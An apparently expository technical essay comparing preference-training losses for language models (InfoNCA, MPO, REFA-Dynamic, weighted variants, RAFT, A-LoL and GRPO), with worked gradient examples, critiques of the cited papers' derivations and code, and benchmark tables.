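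If responses below the mean reward are left out of the denominator, a group with only one response above the mean gives no gradient. Take rewards of 9, 3, 2 and 2, with a mean of 4. The response with reward 9 is alone in both the numerator and the denominator, so its share is always 1 and the loss is always log 1, or 0, whatever probability the model gives it. With the other responses left in the denominator, the gradient pushes that response up by about 0.75 at the start. Every pair with unequal rewards also has only one response above its mean, so a model trained with this version of the loss would learn nothing from ordinary preference pairs.

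The bad responses are useful in the denominator because, without them, a lone good response would always have a share of 1, and the loss could not raise its probability. Good-only training avoids this problem by raising log π_θ(y|x) directly, without a denominator made of the group.

Neither version of the cut trains on a group whose rewards are all equal, because no response is strictly above the mean. InfoNCA gives the responses in such a group equal targets. With a reference model, these targets match the starting shares, so the loss doesn't change the model at first. Without one, InfoNCA evens out the model's probabilities for the tied responses, even if all of them are bad.

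### What the cut discards

The cut preserves the ratios between the good responses' targets. At τ = 1, the target for the response with reward 8 is e (about 2.7) times the target for the response with reward 7, both before and after the cut. The cut also preserves the contrast with the bad responses. The loss still pushes each bad response down by an amount that depends on its share, so it pushes hardest on the one the model most favors.

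The cut at the mean removes the distinction between bad responses. The responses with rewards 3 and 2 both have a target of zero, so if they start with equal shares and their scores move independently, their shares stay equal throughout training. Under InfoNCA at τ = 1, the response with reward 3 would end with 2.7 times the share of the other. Losing the distinction matters little if both become very rare, but a mediocre response just under the mean gets the same target as a terrible one.

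The cut loses the most information about responses near the mean. Suppose four responses have rewards 8, 7, x and 2. The third is above the group mean if x is more than about 5.67, so a 6 counts as good and a 5 as bad. At τ = 5, InfoNCA gives this response a target of 0.240 if GPT-4 rates it 6 and 0.206 if it rates it 5. With the cut, the same one-point difference lowers the rescaled target from 0.269 to 0, and the loss then pushes the response's probability down indefinitely. A judge might well change its rating by one point on a second reading.

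Soft targets are meant to preserve this sort of gradation. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) studies them in pairwise training of reward models, where a target between 0.5 and 1 can distinguish a near tie from a clear preference. It compares soft targets kept with their own pairs against the same targets reassigned among pairs, and against averaged targets. Keeping each target with its own pair preserved the largest preference margins under all five training objectives tested, but accuracy was comparable. The gradations evidently affected how strongly the reward model separated two responses, but had little effect on which it ranked higher. A language model trained directly on groups might behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that finer targets always produce better rankings.

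### Competition among the good responses

Gupta and colleagues also object to the cut loss itself, using responses rated 8, 7, 3 and 2 as an example. After the cut, the term for the response rated 8 pushes down the one rated 7, and vice versa. They call these signals contradictory and expect them to slow training.

The results for the summed gradient are more mixed. With equal shares and τ = 1, the 7 gets +0.200 from its own term and −0.182 from the 8's term, for a total of +0.019. At τ = 5, both good responses rise, by 0.219 and 0.146, and the bad ones fall by the same total. At τ = 0.5, the 7 falls by 0.131, as it does under InfoNCA without the cut. A good response rises as long as its share is below t_i/T. Several good responses can meet this condition at once early in training, while the bad responses still have a large combined share.

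Later in training, once the bad shares are negligible, the good shares add up to almost one, so the 7 can gain only if the 8 loses. Gupta and colleagues are right that the good responses compete at this stage, but this isn't clearly a defect, because the competition is how the loss sets the ratio between them. If the 8 holds 0.90 and the 7 holds 0.0989, the loss moves share to the 7 until the ratio is 2.7 to 1. A ratio like this is useful to someone who trusts a one-point difference in GPT-4's ratings, but the competition is wasted effort for someone who regards the 8 and the 7 as simply two good answers.

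Their next proposal removes the competition by using −log q for the single best response alone. With no ties, this is the small-τ limit of InfoNCA, which Chen and colleagues had already described. It treats every other good response as a bad one. Gupta and colleagues note that with ratings of 8, 8, 1 and 1, the loss promotes one of the 8s at the other's expense. If all four responses start with equal shares, the other 8 gets a push of −0.25, the same as each of the 1s. InfoNCA's small-τ limit handles this group better, because the softmax splits the target evenly between the tied responses and both 8s get a push of +0.25.

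### Whether bad responses should vanish

The argument about gradients stems from a disagreement about where training should end. Chen et al. and Gupta et al. derive the same endpoint for InfoNCA with β = 1, a model whose probabilities are proportional to μ(y|x) · exp(r/τ). Chen et al. present this as a guarantee because it is the optimum of the usual KL-penalized objective. Gupta et al. call it skewed and describe μ as a lasting bias that keeps the model from learning the preferences in the data.

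Calling this endpoint a flaw presumes that the objective is wrong, either because it keeps μ or because it leaves bad responses any probability. These two complaints also conflict. Gupta and colleagues first recommend removing μ so the model's probabilities can match the targets directly. They then find that the resulting loss raises the probability of bad responses, and the unequal-share example shows that removing μ is a large part of the reason. A developer mainly worried about that increase could keep the reference model and would not need the cut for that purpose.

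A better argument for the cut, which doesn't depend on the single-term lemmas, is that InfoNCA uses one τ for every reward gap. The 8 and the 7 are one point apart, and the 7 and the 3 are four points apart, so the ratio of the 7's target to the 3's is always the fourth power of the ratio of the 8's target to the 7's. Making the 3's target a hundred times smaller than the 7's requires a τ of about 0.87, and then the 8's target is 3.2 times the 7's. No τ makes the targets of the 8 and the 7 nearly equal and the 3's negligible. With the cut, τ = 5 gives the good responses targets of 0.55 and 0.45 and the bad ones zero.

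The KL penalty for abandoning bad responses is also small. The penalty is an average over what the trained model writes, so a response it never writes adds nothing directly. If half of μ's responses to a prompt are bad, a model that never produces them and keeps the rest in proportion has a KL divergence from μ of only log 2, about 0.69. The usual optimum keeps some bad responses because their rewards are finite, and removing the last bit of their probability would increase the expected reward by less than it would increase the KL penalty.

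In that objective, the cut is equivalent to setting the reward of every response at or below its group's mean to minus infinity. This seems a tolerable exaggeration for a response rated 2 in a group with an 8. But the mean depends on the group, so the cut treats the 5 in a group rated 6, 6, 6 and 5 the same way. InfoNCA at τ = 5 would give that response a target of 0.214, barely below the 0.262 for each of the others.

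## MPO and REFA-Dynamic: the good group against the whole group

The one-versus-all loss raises the 8 partly by pushing down the 7, which is also a good response. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by adding up the good responses' shares before taking the logarithm. They call this loss multi-preference optimization (MPO), and REFA-Dynamic is its reference-free version. Both losses use the bad responses only as a contrast.

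### One fraction for the whole group

Let Q be the combined share of the responses whose reward is above the group mean r̄. The loss is its negative logarithm:

Q = the sum of q_i over every i with r_i > r̄

L_MPO = −log Q

The shares q_i are the same as in InfoNCA, so each score still compares the trained model with the reference model μ. A bad response appears only in the denominator of Q. Gupta and colleagues take the formula from choice theory. If someone picks one response from the group with probability proportional to exp(s_i), Q is the probability that they pick a good one.

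With one good response and one bad one,

Q = exp(s_w) / (exp(s_w) + exp(s_l)) = σ(s_w − s_l)

and MPO is exactly DPO. With one good response and several bad ones, it is the one-versus-all loss.

The cut version of InfoNCA adds up the logarithms of the good shares, while MPO takes the logarithm of their sum. This matters when a good response has almost no share. Suppose the shares of the 8, 7, 3 and 2 are 0.001, 0.989, 0.005 and 0.005. The cut loss at τ = 1 is about 5.0, because the 8's share is far below its target. MPO's loss is 0.01, because the 7 alone brings Q to about 0.99.

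### How the push divides

The loss is the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated scores minus the logarithm of the sum for the good responses. Differentiating both parts and reversing the sign gives the push on each score:

bad response: −q_i

good response: q_i/Q − q_i = q_i · (1 − Q)/Q

Suppose training has reached shares of 0.05, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20. Q is then 0.50, and the factor (1 − Q)/Q is 1.

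| Response | Share | Push, MPO | Push, InfoNCA at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 (reward 8) | 0.05 | +0.050 | +0.676 |
| y_2 (reward 7) | 0.45 | +0.450 | −0.183 |
| y_3 (reward 3) | 0.30 | −0.300 | −0.295 |
| y_4 (reward 2) | 0.20 | −0.200 | −0.198 |

The two losses treat the bad responses almost identically here but differ on the good ones. InfoNCA lowers the response with reward 7 and raises the one with reward 8. MPO raises both, but it raises the 7 nine times as strongly because the 7's share is nine times as large. In MPO, the rewards determine only which side of the mean a response falls on, and its share determines how strongly the loss raises or lowers it.

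MPO's pushes have the same form as InfoNCA's, t_i − q_i, with a target of q_i/Q for each good response and zero for each bad one. The 8 and the 7 therefore have targets of 0.1 and 0.9, which is how the model already divides its preference between them, so the targets change as the model does. As long as the group contains a bad response, MPO pushes all the good responses up together, as Gupta and colleagues wanted. But if the model strongly prefers the 7 to the 8, MPO widens the gap.

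At the start of training with a reference model, the shares are equal, so both good responses get a push of +0.25 and both bad ones get −0.25. The pushes become uneven only once training has made the shares unequal.

### Zero is a limit

Gupta and colleagues prove a lemma that places MPO's stationary point where the probabilities of all the bad responses approach zero. Like the cut loss, MPO has no stationary point at finite scores, because the push of −q_i shrinks but never reaches zero. The lemma correctly describes the direction of training, although training never reaches that limit.

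A finite run can also end far from the limit. Suppose the two good responses share one score and the two bad ones share another. Raising Q from 0.5 to 0.9 then requires a score gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. At β = 0.01, the setting Gupta and colleagues list for MPO, the log-ratios must differ by 220, or 0.73 per token for responses of 300 tokens.

Another appendix result is right only for the first step. In it, the good responses' scores rise by the same amount at every step, which for DPO gives ηt/2 after t steps at learning rate η. The derivation assumes that good and bad responses have the same score at every step, but the first update separates them, and the increases then shrink.

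The limit also does not determine how the good responses divide the remaining share. The cut loss at τ = 1 moves the 8 and the 7 towards a ratio of 2.7 to 1. MPO's loss approaches zero for any ratio, so the final ratio depends on the initial shares and how training changed them. A rising Q also doesn't guarantee that good responses become more likely in absolute terms. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that even in DPO, both responses may lose probability while their ratio improves.

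### REFA-Dynamic: the same contrast without a reference model

REFA-Dynamic replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token, where |y| is the number of tokens:

s_i = β · log π_θ(y_i|x) / |y_i|

It also multiplies the bad responses' part of the denominator by a number γ. If G is the sum of exp(s_i) over the good responses and B is the sum over the bad ones,

L_REFA-Dynamic = −log(G / (G + γ · B))

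With one winner and one loser, this becomes −log σ(s_w − s_l − log γ), which is the SimPO loss of Meng and colleagues. The winner's score must exceed the loser's by a margin, here log γ. Gupta and colleagues use γ = 2 for base models and mostly 3 or 4 for instruction-tuned ones. If all four scores in the example are equal, γ = 2 raises the size of every push from 0.25 to 0.33.

The gradient formulas are otherwise the same, so no bad response is pushed up even though the shares now start unequal. This answers the objection to reference-free InfoNCA. But the push is divided unevenly among the good responses from the first step. If the model's average log-probability per token is 0.3 higher for the 7 than for the 8, the 7 gets about 2.5 times the push of the 8 at β = 3, the setting for the Mistral base model. At β = 10, the setting for the instruction-tuned Llama model, it gets 20 times as much.

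### Weighting by distance from the mean

Apart from their shares, MPO treats the 3 and the 2 alike. Using more than two groups is one remedy, which Gupta and colleagues leave to future work. *Mult-DPO* (2026), a method for recommender systems, extends a different group version of DPO to several ordered groups. Its model fills the groups from the top, so each lower group is compared only with the items that remain. If the 8 and the 7 were in the top group, the 3 in the next and the 2 in the last, a further term in the loss would raise the 3 relative to the 2.

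Gupta and colleagues instead keep two groups and weight each response by its reward. They multiply exp(s_i) by a weight w_i wherever it occurs in the loss:

absolute weighting: w_i = exp(α · |r_i − r̄|)

signed weighting: w_i = exp(α · (r_i − r̄))

W-MPO, as the main text defines it, uses the absolute form. W-REFA, the weighted version of REFA-Dynamic, uses the signed form. The gradient keeps its shape, with weighted shares p_i = w_i q_i / (w_1 q_1 + … + w_K q_K) in place of q_i. A bad response therefore gets a push of −p_i, and a smaller weight makes that push weaker. With α = 0.5, γ = 1 and equal starting shares, the pushes are

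| Response | Push, no weights | Absolute weight | Push | Signed weight | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 (reward 8) | +0.250 | 4.48 | +0.311 | 4.48 | +0.047 |
| y_2 (reward 7) | +0.250 | 2.72 | +0.189 | 2.72 | +0.029 |
| y_3 (reward 3) | −0.250 | 2.72 | −0.189 | 0.37 | −0.047 |
| y_4 (reward 2) | −0.250 | 4.48 | −0.311 | 0.22 | −0.029 |

Absolute weighting pushes hardest on the best and the worst responses. Signed weighting also favors the 8 over the 7, but it pushes the 2 down less than the 3 and shrinks every push in the group. With the unequal shares used earlier, the push on the 2 is −0.284 with absolute weights, −0.028 with signed weights, and −0.200 without weights.

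This is the reverse of what Gupta and colleagues intend. They say they use weights because "the truly poor responses should have a stronger negative influence" than responses just below average, and they describe the signed term as a penalty on responses far below the mean. But the penalty lowers the response's score inside the loss without changing the model's probability for it. The loss is then small before the model has learned anything, as if the model had already learned to avoid the bad response.

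With two responses, signed weighting weakens the initial push to separate them. For rewards of 8 and 2 and α = 0.5, the DPO loss becomes −log σ(s_w − s_l + 3), and the initial gradient with respect to s_w − s_l has magnitude 0.047 rather than 0.5. SimPO subtracts a margin instead, which strengthens the push. Absolute weighting gives both responses the same weight because they are equally far from the mean, so the weights cancel and the loss is ordinary DPO.

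An appendix to *REFA* also allows squaring the deviation. The square is positive on both sides of the mean, so the 2 again gets a larger weight than the 3 and the weakening disappears. Gupta and colleagues report that squaring often worked best for REFA-Dynamic. Their list of hyperparameters has no row for W-REFA, so it is unclear whether its scores come from signed or squared deviations. If W-REFA used signed deviations with the α of 0.01 and β of 3 listed for REFA-Dynamic on the Mistral base model, its algorithm would give the 2 a weight of 0.91, and the weakening would be slight.

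W-MPO has a similar ambiguity. The main text, one appendix and the printed code use absolute deviations, but a second appendix uses signed deviations in both its formula and its algorithm. The code also divides the rewards by α and multiplies the deviation by β. At the stated settings of α = 10 and β = 0.01, each reward point of deviation adds only 0.001 to the score. The response with reward 2 then has a weight of 1.003, and its first push differs from MPO's by about 0.0001. If the experiments used that code with those settings, the weights can hardly explain any difference between W-MPO and MPO.

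A separate test of α is also hard to interpret. Gupta and colleagues report that setting it to 0.01 compressed the reward differences too much and reduced W-MPO's win rate on one benchmark from 20.3 to 14.4 percent. But if the differences were compressed, every weight would be close to 1 and W-MPO would be nearly identical to MPO, which scored 18.4 percent on the same benchmark. The code divides by α, so a value of 0.01 would enlarge the differences instead. The weight of the 2 would then be about 20, and excessive weighting would be a more plausible cause of the drop.

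### The length shortcut

Gupta and colleagues argue that dividing by the number of tokens, which removes the advantage of short responses, creates a different shortcut. Language models usually predict later tokens of a coherent text more easily than earlier ones, so the average log-probability per token tends to rise with length. Gupta and colleagues plot this trend on UltraFeedback for the Mistral and Llama base models.

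Suppose a bad response has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token over 300 tokens, but −0.7 over its first 100. At β = 3, the full response has a score of −1.5 and the first 100 tokens alone have a score of −2.1, so truncating the response there multiplies exp(s_i) by 0.55. A model could therefore lower the loss by learning to end bad responses early, without learning what makes them bad.

The formal argument treats a response's length as something training can change, but in a single training step the text is fixed and only the token probabilities change. The shortcut could still work through those probabilities. If the model gives more probability to the end-of-sequence token partway through a bad response, the actual next token becomes less likely and the response's score falls. A model trained this way would tend to stop early when it starts writing something similar. Training can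 also have the opposite effect, because lowering the probability of the end-of-sequence token at the end of the bad response makes the model more likely to continue.

REFA's remedy is a penalty on ending early. For each response in the group, the loss gains

λ · P(end of sequence at position |y|) · (length of the longest response − |y|)

At λ = 0.00005, a 100-token response adds a penalty of 0.009 if the longest response in its group has 300 tokens and the model gives its ending a probability of 0.9. Raising λ made the Mistral base model's answers longer, and moderate values gave better win rates than no penalty. The penalty applies to both good and bad responses, so it also discourages the model from ending a good short answer where it should.

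### What the benchmarks compare

The results below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which correct for answer length. The base models were first fine-tuned on example conversations and then trained on UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt. The instruction-tuned models were trained on their own responses.

| Loss | Mistral-7B base | Llama-3-8B base | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
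|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 16.6 | 16.9 | 26.8 | 40.3 |
| InfoNCA | 14.8 | 15.9 | – | – |
| One versus all | 15.2 | 17.3 | – | – |
| MPO | 18.4 | 18.4 | 28.2 | 49.0 |
| W-MPO | 20.3 | 20.1 | 29.5 | 52.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 44.7 |
| REFA-InfoNCA | 20.4 | 22.8 | 30.2 | 42.8 |
| REFA one versus all | 20.4 | 25.5 | 33.1 | 49.6 |
| REFA-Dynamic | 22.8 | 25.6 | 32.5 | 49.7 |
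| W-REFA | 24.6 | 26.6 | – | – |

REFA-InfoNCA is the reference-free, length-normalized version of InfoNCA. Standard errors for the instruction-tuned models are between 1.3 and 1.6 points, so differences of one or two points are weak evidence on their own. Weighting raised the score in all six comparisons, by 1.0 to 3.1 points, which is better evidence than any single gain. However, it did not help the Llama base model on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, where W-REFA scored 23.7 and REFA-Dynamic scored 25.4.

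REFA-Dynamic removes MPO's reference model, normalizes for length, adds γ and penalizes early endings, so its gain over MPO can't be credited to any one change. SimPO, which trains on pairs, already scores above W-MPO on both base models. On the Mistral base model, REFA-Dynamic leads SimPO by 1.3 points, but SimPO is slightly ahead on the uncorrected win rate and on Arena-Hard.

The one-versus-all rows help separate the effect of how bad responses are treated from the effect of how good ones are. Neither one-versus-all nor MPO gives the bad responses a target, but only MPO treats the second good response as good. On the Mistral base model, one-versus-all does about as well as InfoNCA, and MPO does 3.2 points better. The REFA versions show the same pattern, with scores of 20.4, 20.4 and 22.8. Most of the improvement on this model therefore seems to come from treating more than one response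 as good.

The pattern reverses on the instruction-tuned Llama model, where REFA-InfoNCA scores 42.8, one-versus-all 49.6 and REFA-Dynamic 49.7. Treating the second-best response as good made no measurable difference here, and one-versus-all was slightly ahead on the instruction-tuned Mistral model, at 33.1 to 32.5. In both one-versus-all and REFA-Dynamic, the worst responses have no term of their own and count extra in the denominator, which could explain the gain of nearly seven points over REFA-InfoNCA on Llama. But REFA-InfoNCA used τ = 1 in this setting, at which a response five reward points below the best has a target under 1 percent. If the reward model's scores were that far apart, the bad responses already had almost no target, so dropping their terms would have changed little.

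Neither paper includes the cleanest comparison, which would train InfoNCA at a large τ with and without the terms for low-reward responses and change nothing else. The closest is a test of γ on the Mistral base model, where the length-controlled win rate rose until γ = 3 and then fell slightly. The uncorrected win rate also fell beyond 3. Moderate extra emphasis on the bad responses seems to help, but the test doesn't isolate their effect, because the upward and downward pushes in a group always have equal totals. If the scores start equal, raising γ from 1 to 3 increases every push from 0.25 to 0.375, on the good responses as well as the bad.

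### Five samples, and more

The experiments on the instruction-tuned models selected the groups by rank rather than by the mean. Of the five responses to each prompt, the two that the Skywork reward model scored highest counted as good and the two it scored lowest counted as bad. With rewards of 9, 8, 7.5, 7 and 2, this rule discards the 7.5 and counts the 7 as bad, although both are above the mean of 6.7. The printed MPO code, however, divides any group at its own mean. Given the remaining four responses, whose mean is 6.5, it would count the 7 as good again.

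The DPO and SimPO scores for these models come from Meng and colleagues, who labeled their responses with a different reward model, PairRM. MPO's 8.7-point lead over DPO on the Llama model could therefore come from the loss, the reward model, or both. The three REFA losses can be compared without this problem because they all used the same reward model.

Gupta and colleagues also varied the number of responses per prompt from two to eight, again with the instruction-tuned Llama model, and found consistent gains on AlpacaEval 2. With the Mistral model, MPO trained on a quarter of the data had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO trained on half of it. MPO also did better than DPO for the same training time. Gupta and colleagues conclude that extra suboptimal responses improve learning, and that when the total number of responses is fixed, it is better to use fewer prompts with more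 responses each.

Their theoretical argument for using more responses would apply equally to training on good responses alone. It shows that, for an attribute such as length, the expected difference between the average over n good responses and the true average for good responses is at most a constant divided by √n. The proof assumes that the trained model reproduces the sample average. It never uses the MPO loss, which favors the good responses with the largest shares.

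The experiment with two to eight responses has a related problem. Chen and colleagues kept the best response in every group, and the best of eight samples is usually better than the best of two. The gain may therefore come partly from better good responses and not only from more bad ones.

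## RAFT and A-LoL: training on the good responses alone

MPO and REFA-Dynamic keep the bad responses in the denominator. Good-only training leaves them out of the loss completely:

L_good = −(the sum of w_i · log π_θ(y_i|x) over the selected responses)

If every weight w_i is 1, this is the ordinary loss for fine-tuning on example responses, with a reward deciding which examples to use.

A bad response can still become less likely, because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to one. At each position in a response, the model computes a number called a logit for every token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the next token of a selected response has probability p, the loss pushes its logit up by 1 − p and every other token's logit down by that token's own probability.

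Suppose that after "17 × 6 =" the model assigns probability 0.6 to "102", 0.3 to "112" and 0.1 to "the". Training on a solution that continues with "102" raises that token's logit by 0.4 and lowers the other two by 0.3 and 0.1. The logit for "112" falls further than the logit for "the" only because "112" was more likely, since the loss does not mark it as an error. If the model had assigned 0.3 to "the", which might begin the correct continuation "the answer is 102", its logit would also have fallen by 0.3.

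### RAFT: keep the best of K

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) repeatedly samples K responses from the current model for each of 2,048 prompts, scores them with a reward model, and fine-tunes on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The selected responses all have equal weight. In the running example, RAFT trains on the response rated 8 and drops the 7 along with the 3 and the 2. At K = 32, each round produces 65,536 responses and trains on 2,048 of them, or about 3 percent.

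Under this rule, bad responses should end up with very low probability, even though the loss never pushes them down directly. Let F be the fraction of the model's responses that score lower than a given response. With no ties, that response is the best of eight only if the other seven all score lower, which has probability F^7. It can occupy any of the eight places, so a model that exactly reproduced the distribution of selected responses would multiply the response's probability by 8 · F^7. A response of median quality would keep only about 6 percent of its former probability, and only about the top 26 percent of responses would become more likely.

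In practice, training falls short of this. In one run with K = 8, the best responses from the starting model had a mean reward of 2.48, while the model averaged 2.14 on held-out prompts after all rounds of training.

The main experiment used LLaMA-7B and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. The human-preferred responses had a mean reward of 1.873. Fine-tuning on them gave a model with a mean reward of 0.772, and RAFT with K = 32 raised it to 2.294. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual reinforcement-learning method for this task, reached 2.077. On 100 prompts, human judges preferred RAFT's answer 66 times and PPO's 14 times, with 20 ties.

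The comparison with PPO is not entirely even. Memory limits led Dong and colleagues to train PPO through small added matrices, while RAFT updated the whole model. PPO also did better with a weaker KL penalty, reaching a reward of 2.16 and losing to RAFT by a narrower margin among the human judges, 44 to 32. But RAFT clearly worked, and it took 5 to 7 hours depending on its settings, compared with 8.7 hours for the fastest PPO run.

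### A-LoL: keep what beats the expected reward

RAFT needs several responses to a prompt to choose the best. Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, describe a method called A-LoL that can judge a single response from an existing dataset. It compares the response's reward with V(x), an estimate of the average reward that the reference model would get on that prompt:

A = r(x,y) − V(x)

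A-LoL drops every response whose advantage, A, is zero or negative. If V(x) is 5, the responses with rewards of 8 and 7 stay, with advantages of 3 and 2, and the cut at the group mean keeps the same two. The two rules differ when the whole group is poor. If the reference model usually gets 8 on a prompt and the four responses in the data have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the cut at the mean keeps the first two and A-LoL drops all four.

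The weight of a selected response is its advantage times the ratio π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x), which Baheti and colleagues limit to between 0.1 and 1.9. They also sample training examples in proportion to advantage, so advantage counts twice. At the start of training, when the ratio is 1, the response scored 8 has 2.25 times the influence of the one scored 7. The ratio was above the upper limit in 66 percent of cases and below the lower limit in 23 percent, so it carries little information. A variant that computes a separate ratio for each token hits the limits much less often.

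The main test again used LLaMA-7B and the helpful-and-harmless data, with 143,000 training prompts. A-LoL never trains on the response that human judges rejected, and it also dropped about 46,000 of the preferred responses, or a third of them. That left about a third of all the responses for training. The small network that estimates V(x) learned from only 280 prompts, so some of those 46,000 responses were probably dropped by mistake. Still, when Baheti and colleagues read the 50 preferred responses with the lowest advantages, they judged 26 unsafe, two others inappropriate, and none of the rest high quality.

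| Training | Mean reward | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 44.7 | 51.1 |
| Likelihood on all preferred responses | 51.9 | 43.3 |
| Weights from rewards, none dropped | 55.1 | 38.6 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42.3 |
| A-LoL, ratio per token | 57.6 | 40.1 |
| A-LoL, KL penalty instead of ratio | 57.9 | 44.0 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 66.7 |

DPO, which used the rejected responses, got the highest reward, but its answers were more than 50 percent longer than A-LoL's and less varied. Human judges compared each model's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. For helpfulness, A-LoL won 53.5 percent of these comparisons and DPO won 47.8 percent, but with fewer than 140 comparisons for each model, this difference could easily be due to chance.

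A-LoL also did well when trained on Reddit replies that users had downvoted. It dropped 48 percent of these examples, compared with 36 percent of upvoted replies. The summed score on five qualities, including fluency and safety, was 3.14 after training on the downvoted replies and 3.15 after training on the upvoted ones.

### Why dropping can be safer than pushing down

A-LoL's formula would also work with negative advantages, which would directly lower the probability of bad responses. Baheti and colleagues tried this but got better results by removing those responses from training.

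One reason may be that directly lowering a response's probability has no natural stopping point. When training raises a token's probability p, the gradient on its logit is 1 − p, which shrinks as p approaches 1. A fixed negative weight lowers p instead, but the gradient then grows towards its maximum size as p approaches 0, and log p has no lower bound. The contrastive losses avoid this because their gradient on a bad response shrinks as that response's share of the group falls.

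Good-only training is not automatically stable, though. Without limits on the probability ratio, A-LoL's loss soon became undefined, even though every advantage was positive.

Good responses mislabelled as bad also do less harm when training ignores them. If an automatic checker marks a tenth of the right answers wrong, perhaps because of unusual formatting, training on the good responses alone loses a tenth of its good data. A loss with negative weights would make the model less likely to give those right answers. Dong and colleagues tested noise more generally by adding random numbers to the rewards. RAFT's training curve changed less than PPO's, presumably because the best-scoring response under noisy rewards is usually still fairly good.

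Accepting wrong answers is a bigger problem than rejecting correct ones. Suppose a model answers 5 percent of questions correctly and the checker accepts 5 percent of its wrong answers. Nearly half of the accepted responses are then wrong, and training raises their probability.

Training on good responses alone also works when the responses come from another model. Dong and colleagues trained the smaller GPT-Neo-2.7B on selected responses from LLaMA-7B, and its mean reward rose from −1.23 to 0.74. With its own selected responses, it reached only 0.21. Learning from a stronger model's good answer is useful even if the smaller model would rarely have written it, whereas lowering the probability of a bad answer that the model would almost never write is much less useful.

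### How much data goes unused

Dropping bad responses discards more of the data when good responses are rare. If a model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, the chance that eight sampled solutions are all wrong is 0.95^8, or 66 percent, so about two-thirds of such prompts yield no good response. Taking 32 samples lowers that share to 19 percent, but with either sample size, 95 percent of the samples go unused on average. RAFT's ranking rule would pick a response even from a group that is entirely wrong, so training only on good responses in mathematics also requires checking correctness.

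Not all of this waste is specific to good-only training. A loss that compares responses within a group also learns little or nothing when every answer in the group is equally wrong. With eight samples per group, 34 percent of all samples belong to groups with at least one right answer. Comparing responses would therefore raise the share of samples used from 5 percent to 34 percent, a large gain that still leaves most of the other 95 percent unused.

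The selection also favors easy prompts, so the model gets the least practice on the hard ones, which it most needs to learn. If half the prompts have a success rate of 50 percent and the other half 1 percent, and training keeps every correct answer, then 98 percent of the selected responses come from the easy half.

### When an explicit push down helps

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) use "negative gradient" to mean a direct push down on a response's likelihood. DPO and PPO have a negative gradient, but RAFT does not, and by the same definition neither does A-LoL. The experiments ranged from toy problems with ten-token responses and known rewards to language models trained on real preference data. Methods that used a negative gradient or fresh samples from the current model generally did better than likelihood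 training on fixed data.

How much they helped depended on how likely the best responses were under the reference model. From two toy problems, Tajwar and colleagues conclude that likelihood training can be enough when the highest-reward responses are already common, but that it moves probability away from bad responses too slowly when the highest-reward responses are unlikely.

Suppose, for example, that the best response is very short, but each pair in the data has one response of 150 tokens and one of 200. Training only on the shorter responses teaches a model to write about 150 tokens. A loss that also lowers the probability of the longer ones can teach the model that shorter is better, and its responses may become shorter than any in the data. If the ideal length were instead 150 tokens, this extrapolation would make the responses too short.

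RAFT can improve on its earlier responses without lowering the probability of bad ones, because each round samples from the updated model. For example, if shorter responses earn higher reward and the responses in one round average 150 tokens, the best ones in the next may have 130. A-LoL neither draws new samples nor lowers the probability of bad responses, so it depends more than the other methods on the quality of the original data.

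### Wrong steps in right answers

Training only on good responses has a different weakness in mathematics, where a solution can reach the right answer despite a wrong or irrelevant step. Training on that solution makes the bad step more likely along with the rest. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, studied this with problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on these solutions, then sampled 100 new solutions per problem from the fine-tuned model and kept up to four correct ones for another round of training.

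Training on the model's own correct solutions helped about as much as doubling the original data. But when Setlur and colleagues kept the problems fixed and added more correct solutions to each, performance could level off or fall. They attribute this to the model learning to associate irrelevant steps with success.

Adding wrong solutions helped only when what to contrast was chosen carefully. Standard DPO, which pairs a correct solution with a whole wrong one, hardly improved as the number of problems grew. A wrong solution may contain many sound steps before the mistake, and training against the whole text doesn't separate them from it. The better method trains against the solution up to and including the first step after which the model's continuations usually fail. If the model would succeed 60 percent of the time before a step and 10 percent after it, that step is a good candidate for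 the error.

With these step-level comparisons, the model performed as well as if it had eight times as much of the original data. Training only on the model's own correct solutions accounts for a factor of two, so the wrong solutions contributed about another factor of four. Setlur and colleagues found that the error rate fell roughly as D^−0.15 on the GSM8K benchmark and D^−0.05 on the harder MATH benchmark, where D is the amount of data. Eight times the data therefore reduces errors by only about 27 percent on GSM8K and 10 percent on MATH.

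### RAFT against GRPO

By 2025 many developers were training models for mathematics with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for its R1 model. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, then in a group of one right and three wrong answers, the right answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. GRPO therefore makes wrong answers less likely whenever the group also contains a right one.

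Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared it with RAFT in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, using four samples per prompt. Their RAFT++ adds to RAFT a limited probability ratio much like A-LoL's per-token one. Reinforce is an older method that uses the rewards of 1 and −1 directly as weights. The scores are average accuracies on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
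|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce without all-right and all-wrong groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the Qwen model and 0.8 on the LLaMA model, so leaving out wrong answers hurt performance very little here. Using them badly hurt more, since Reinforce did worse than RAFT++ on both models. Both models started with a higher success rate than in the counting example, so they produced more correct responses for good-only training to use.

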